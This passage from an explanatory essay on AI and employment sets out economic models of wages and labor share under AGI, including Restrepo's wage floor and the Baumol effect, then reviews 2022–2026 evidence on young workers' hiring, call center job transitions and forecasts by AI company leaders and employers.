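A wage of $0.30 would not mean poverty if AI made everything a hundred times cheaper. But some of what people need, such as land and energy, might not get cheaper. Although the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, horses still cost more to keep than their work was worth. Smith accepts that AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food, but he expects governments to prevent it.

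### Restrepo's wage floor and vanishing labor share

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) develops the wage ceiling into a full theory. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute will keep growing. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality and the arts. The economy cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work grows too, so employers eventually use AI for all of it. They may leave some supplementary work to people.

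If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human labor, and A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. Each worker earns A times the compute needed to replace them. People who do supplementary work that AI has not taken over earn less than this, because otherwise employers would automate it.

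In this formula the labor share is H / (Q + H). If H is 100 units and Q is also 100, workers receive half of all income. If Q grows to 9,900, they receive 1%, even though their wages have not fallen. As compute grows without limit, the labor share approaches zero.

Restrepo also finds that total wages under AGI would be at least as high as in an economy without it. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn more. The result applies only to total wages, so particular groups can still lose. The proof fails if workers in the zone would have to compete with AI companies for land or energy, though Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

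Restrepo's result is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two use different baselines. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no compute. Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which machines already do about 61% of tasks and have made the remaining human work more valuable. In their model, the wage after full automation equals what people would earn if machines did nothing. Today's workers could therefore see their wages fall a long way before reaching Restrepo's floor.

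The models differ more deeply over whether AI can eventually do everything. Restrepo assumes that it can, while Korinek and Suh also consider tasks of unlimited complexity, which allow wages to rise forever in their model. Under full automation, labor's share of income falls toward zero in both models.

Restrepo also shows that the path of wages depends on whether compute or algorithms hold up automation. If AI is capable but compute is scarce, total wages rise throughout the transition and workers change tasks gradually. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms are still missing, a group's pay drops suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that only they could do. By the estimates Restrepo cites, all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations per second in 2023 and a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so those computers could match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains.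 If AGI needed as much compute as a brain, compute would be scarce at first, but more efficient software could make it plentiful much sooner.

### Services that people want from people

People might also keep well-paid work because customers want a human to do it. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that advanced AI would change what is scarce without ending scarcity. He gives the example of Starbucks, which tried to run its cafes with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Similarly, AEI's *The End of Work* predicts that richer customers will prefer live musicians and human caregivers.

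The Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, helps explain how such services could come to dominate employment. Suppose a worker can make one chair or give one haircut an hour, and each sells for $20. Machines then raise output to four chairs an hour. If chairs still cost $20, chair makers can earn $80 an hour, and barbers must earn about as much or they will switch to making chairs. A haircut now costs $80, so barbers earn four times as much as before, although they still give only one haircut an hour. If people keep buying one haircut for every chair, haircuts' share of both spending and working hours rises from half to 80%.

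This helped workers in the past because the industries with rising productivity still needed people and competed for them. If AI made the chairs with no workers at all, barbers could not threaten to leave for the chair factory. Their pay would depend on how much customers would spend on human barbers and how many displaced workers had become barbers.

Demand for human services could still support high wages. Suppose workers now receive 60 out of a total income of 100. AI raises income to 1,000, and people spend 10% of it on human services. Workers then receive 100, more than before, even though their share has fallen from 60% to 10%. If people spend only 2% on human services, workers receive 20, down from 60.

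Nobody knows what that percentage would be. Rich people today employ many others, but they are choosing among today's products, and AI could create new ones that they like better. The Starbucks example shows that customers value hospitality, but not that they would pay extra for a person if a machine were equally hospitable. Restrepo doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if an AI therapist were far better and always available. Korinek and Suh are more open to the possibility. They use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as being a priest or judge, and find that wages could keep growing if there were enough of these jobs. Some horses also kept a role after machines replaced them on farms. Olmstead and Rhode report that the country had 5.3 million horses in 1999, nearly all for recreation, which is about a fifth of the number of horses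 and mules on farms in 1918.

### Choosing to augment people

Erik Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022) argues that whether AI leaves people well-paid work depends partly on the choices people make. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. Brynjolfsson argues that engineers and companies put too much effort into imitating people, which makes workers replaceable and weakens their bargaining power. AI that augments people, helping them do new things, keeps them necessary and can create more value. But he argues that businesses have too much incentive to automate, partly because the US taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work.

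Support for steering AI toward complementing people has since grown. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a statement in which economists called for incentives and institutions that would do this.

Such policies could make a large difference while people still have useful abilities that AI lacks. Under AGI, keeping people necessary would mean holding back machines that could do the work without them. In Korinek and Suh's model, a government that slows automation can keep wages growing indefinitely. The loss of output is small at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost all of what it could have produced. Society would then lose far less by letting machines do the work and sharing the proceeds, provided that workers could rely on receiving their share.

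### Whether people could keep an income without work

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies that can rely on AI would lose their reasons to invest in people. The name comes from the "resource curse" in countries that live on oil. A government that can fund itself from oil has less need of its citizens' taxes and skills, and so less reason to educate or listen to them.

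*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, governments and companies need people less, even if no AI system rebels and nobody seizes power. Companies and countries that keep people in charge may lose out to those that do not, and the winners can use their wealth to change the rules in their favor. People could then struggle to defend a basic income, because they could no longer threaten to stop working.

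The main objection is that people can have political power without working. Retired people vote and have kept their pensions. Norway has remained a democracy while getting part of its income from oil. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point to Alaska, where voters approved a permanent oil fund by two to one and the state pays almost every resident a yearly dividend. AI could also make societies so rich that supporting everyone would take only a small part of their income.

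These examples show that people can secure an income that does not depend on their work. But no democracy has yet had to support nearly all of its citizens when its government and employers had little need of their labor, which is the case that worries Drago, Laine and Kulveit. Pensioners live alongside workers who expect to draw pensions themselves, and Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil. Alaska's dividend was $1,884 in 2014, far too little to live on. Owning property would not yet protect most people either, since the poorest half of the population generally owns about 5% of wealth or less.

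## Early data on AI and jobs, and what experts and the public expect

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and brought generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, to a mass audience. Total employment has held up since then, as it did while farm work declined. The clearest job losses so far are among young people starting office careers.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed US evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks full-time workers at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. The data cover between 3.5 and 5 million people a month from January 2021 to June 2026. The study divides occupations into five groups by how much of their work language models could take over or assist.

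Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the group most exposed to AI, so there was no general loss of jobs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other three, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

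Growth in less exposed occupations has only partly made up for the loss. Exposed occupations employed 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in 2022, so their decline cut the age group's employment by about 6%. Other occupations added back about 4%, leaving young workers' total employment 2% lower, while employment grew in every older age group. The main sample excludes firms that opened after January 2021, which may have created some of the new work. The gap remains when firms can enter and leave the sample, but ADP's clients may not fully reflect new businesses.

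The losses also depend on how people use AI. Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, distinguishes between users who hand a task over to the model and users who get help with their own work. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users often handed tasks over. Where AI mostly supported people, employment was flat or rising, although this pattern is less clear in more recent usage data.

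Base pay has barely reacted. British handloom weavers had the opposite experience, since their earnings collapsed long before their numbers fell.

### Whether AI is the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use their figures to describe what happened and do not claim that AI caused it. To test other explanations, they compared the occupations most and least exposed to AI, adjusting for other differences between them.

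Change in employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, November 2022 to June 2026:

| Adjusted for | Difference, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college education | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

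Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Remote work is a more plausible explanation, because many jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can help with. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that this overlap makes it premature to blame AI for weak junior hiring. But most of the gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work.

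Adjusting for education changes the result most. It halves the gap, and chance could explain what is left. A general slump in hiring graduates would produce this result even if AI had no effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which favors AI as a cause.

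Researchers also dispute the timing. Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject AI as the explanation, and the more and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the exposed occupations were back near their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline was more than a correction. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their results, also reports a larger gap in ADP's data than in national surveys.

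Government records are consistent with the payroll data. In *You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, Tucker compared industries within each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustment.

The French results are similar. In a Banque de France article of October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Total employment does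 not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

In November 2026, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a broader slowdown. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown by December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI.

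Taken together, these studies make it likely that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but they do not establish by how much.

### Fewer hires, but few signs of extra layoffs

Employment in an occupation can shrink because people lose their jobs or because employers hire fewer newcomers. In the ADP data, the employment gap between more and less exposed young workers comes from hiring. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed. Tucker also traces most of the decline to hiring, and in France, contract terminations have fallen along with hires. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

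AI may therefore be taking over beginners' tasks without causing many layoffs. That is easier on current workers than mass layoffs, and it resembles the decline of farming before 1945, when much of the adjustment could come from young people choosing other work. But a farm child could choose before learning a trade, whereas a graduate who cannot find a first job has already paid for the training. Employers that stop offering entry-level jobs may also run short of experienced workers later, because those jobs are where people gain experience.

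Hiring data also don't show whether displaced workers find better jobs, the central question in the argument from farming. Someone an employer never hired has no old job to compare with a new one, so answering that question requires following people who left a job.

The studies cannot test what AGI would do, either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that employment among experienced workers has held up because AI is better at knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures than at tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. AGI would by definition also be able to do work that depends on tacit knowledge. Healthy employment among experienced workers today is what an optimist would predict, but it also fits Korinek and Suh's model, in which wages can rise for years before automation goes far enough to make them collapse. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its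 Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that researchers cannot yet determine the total effect of even today's AI on jobs, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

### Where call center workers go

Call centers offer some of the best evidence on what happens to people who leave an occupation exposed to AI. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call center employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has now fallen year over year for eight quarters in a row, after no such drop from 2009 until this decline began. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

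In middle-income countries, call center employment used to grow in step with other office work. Since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or fallen, while other white-collar work has kept growing. There are still better jobs to move into, as the argument from farming would predict, but few call center workers reach them. Among those who change jobs:

- 10.8% move into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher.
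- Half move into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

These figures include people who changed jobs for any reason, so they do not isolate the effect of AI. Call center employment has shrunk by only about 2% a year since its peak, roughly the rate at which farming's share of the US workforce fell between 1900 and 1945. Many of the people who changed jobs would probably have done so anyway. Workers displaced by AI could do worse, particularly if many look for work at the same time.

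Farmhands who took factory jobs moved to work that a tractor could not do, but someone who leaves a call center for another job in customer service, sales or office work may be displaced again, because AI can also do parts of those jobs. The forum post *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* finds a similar pattern in the United States, where about half of former call center workers go into sales and other office work.

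The post also describes a strong incentive to automate. A human agent costs $2 to $10 per call, while an AI agent would cost pennies. If AI could handle calls equally well, employers would be willing to pay people very little for the same work. For now, the post argues, the technology is not good enough. Some companies have dismissed their human agents and soon rehired them.

The Philippines is the main counterexample. Its outsourcing industry, which includes call centers, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This does not necessarily contradict Revelio's figures, because those cover the whole world and run into 2026, and the Philippine total includes other kinds of outsourced work.

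AI may be helping the Philippines. Fortune cites research in which an AI tool raised workers' hourly productivity by an average of 14%, and an earlier study in which machine translation of eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5%. The economist Emma Harrington suggests that AI is making it easier to trade labor across countries. If so, some of the Philippine job growth comes from jobs that left richer countries, and we can learn little from it about how workers in those countries have fared.

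Evidence on re-employment in other exposed occupations is thinner. The Bank of Canada found that getting a job has become harder since 2019 for unemployed workers from highly exposed occupations, relative to those from less exposed ones. Workers in highly exposed occupations were no more likely than others to lose or leave a job. The comparison starts three years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of the change. But even if layoffs stay rare, displaced workers could suffer because they may take longer to find another job.

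### What company leaders, employers and the public expect

Some leaders of AI companies expect much larger job losses than the data show so far. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that customer support would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years (cited in an earlier version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The 11% fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations is well short of half, but the five years do not end until 2030.

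Both men sell AI, so when they predict that it will replace a whole occupation, they are also telling customers and investors how capable their products will be. But Amodei's warning could also hurt Anthropic by inviting regulation, so commercial interest alone is a poor reason to dismiss it.

Neither forecast contradicts the argument from farming, because farming lost far more than half of its jobs while total employment grew. Rejecting the argument also requires believing that displaced workers will have no better jobs to move to, either because the change comes too fast or because AI can do the new work too. Amodei's forecast implies a much faster change than the decline of farming, which took most of a century.

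Employers expect a milder effect. Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, report on a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees were using generative AI, mainly in support functions. Firms expected AI to raise productivity and moderately reduce employment over the next three years.

The firms did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. This matters because cheaper food was a large part of the reason work did not run out as farming declined. If AI cuts costs but not prices, the gains go first to the firms' owners, or to the remaining workers if wages rise. Those owners and workers may spend or invest the money in ways that create jobs, but customers benefit more slowly.

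In the 2025 Baromètre du numérique, a French survey on digital technology, 62% of people thought that AI puts jobs at risk, according to the French Treasury. They could still accept the argument from farming, because a worker who loses a job to AI might later find a better one.
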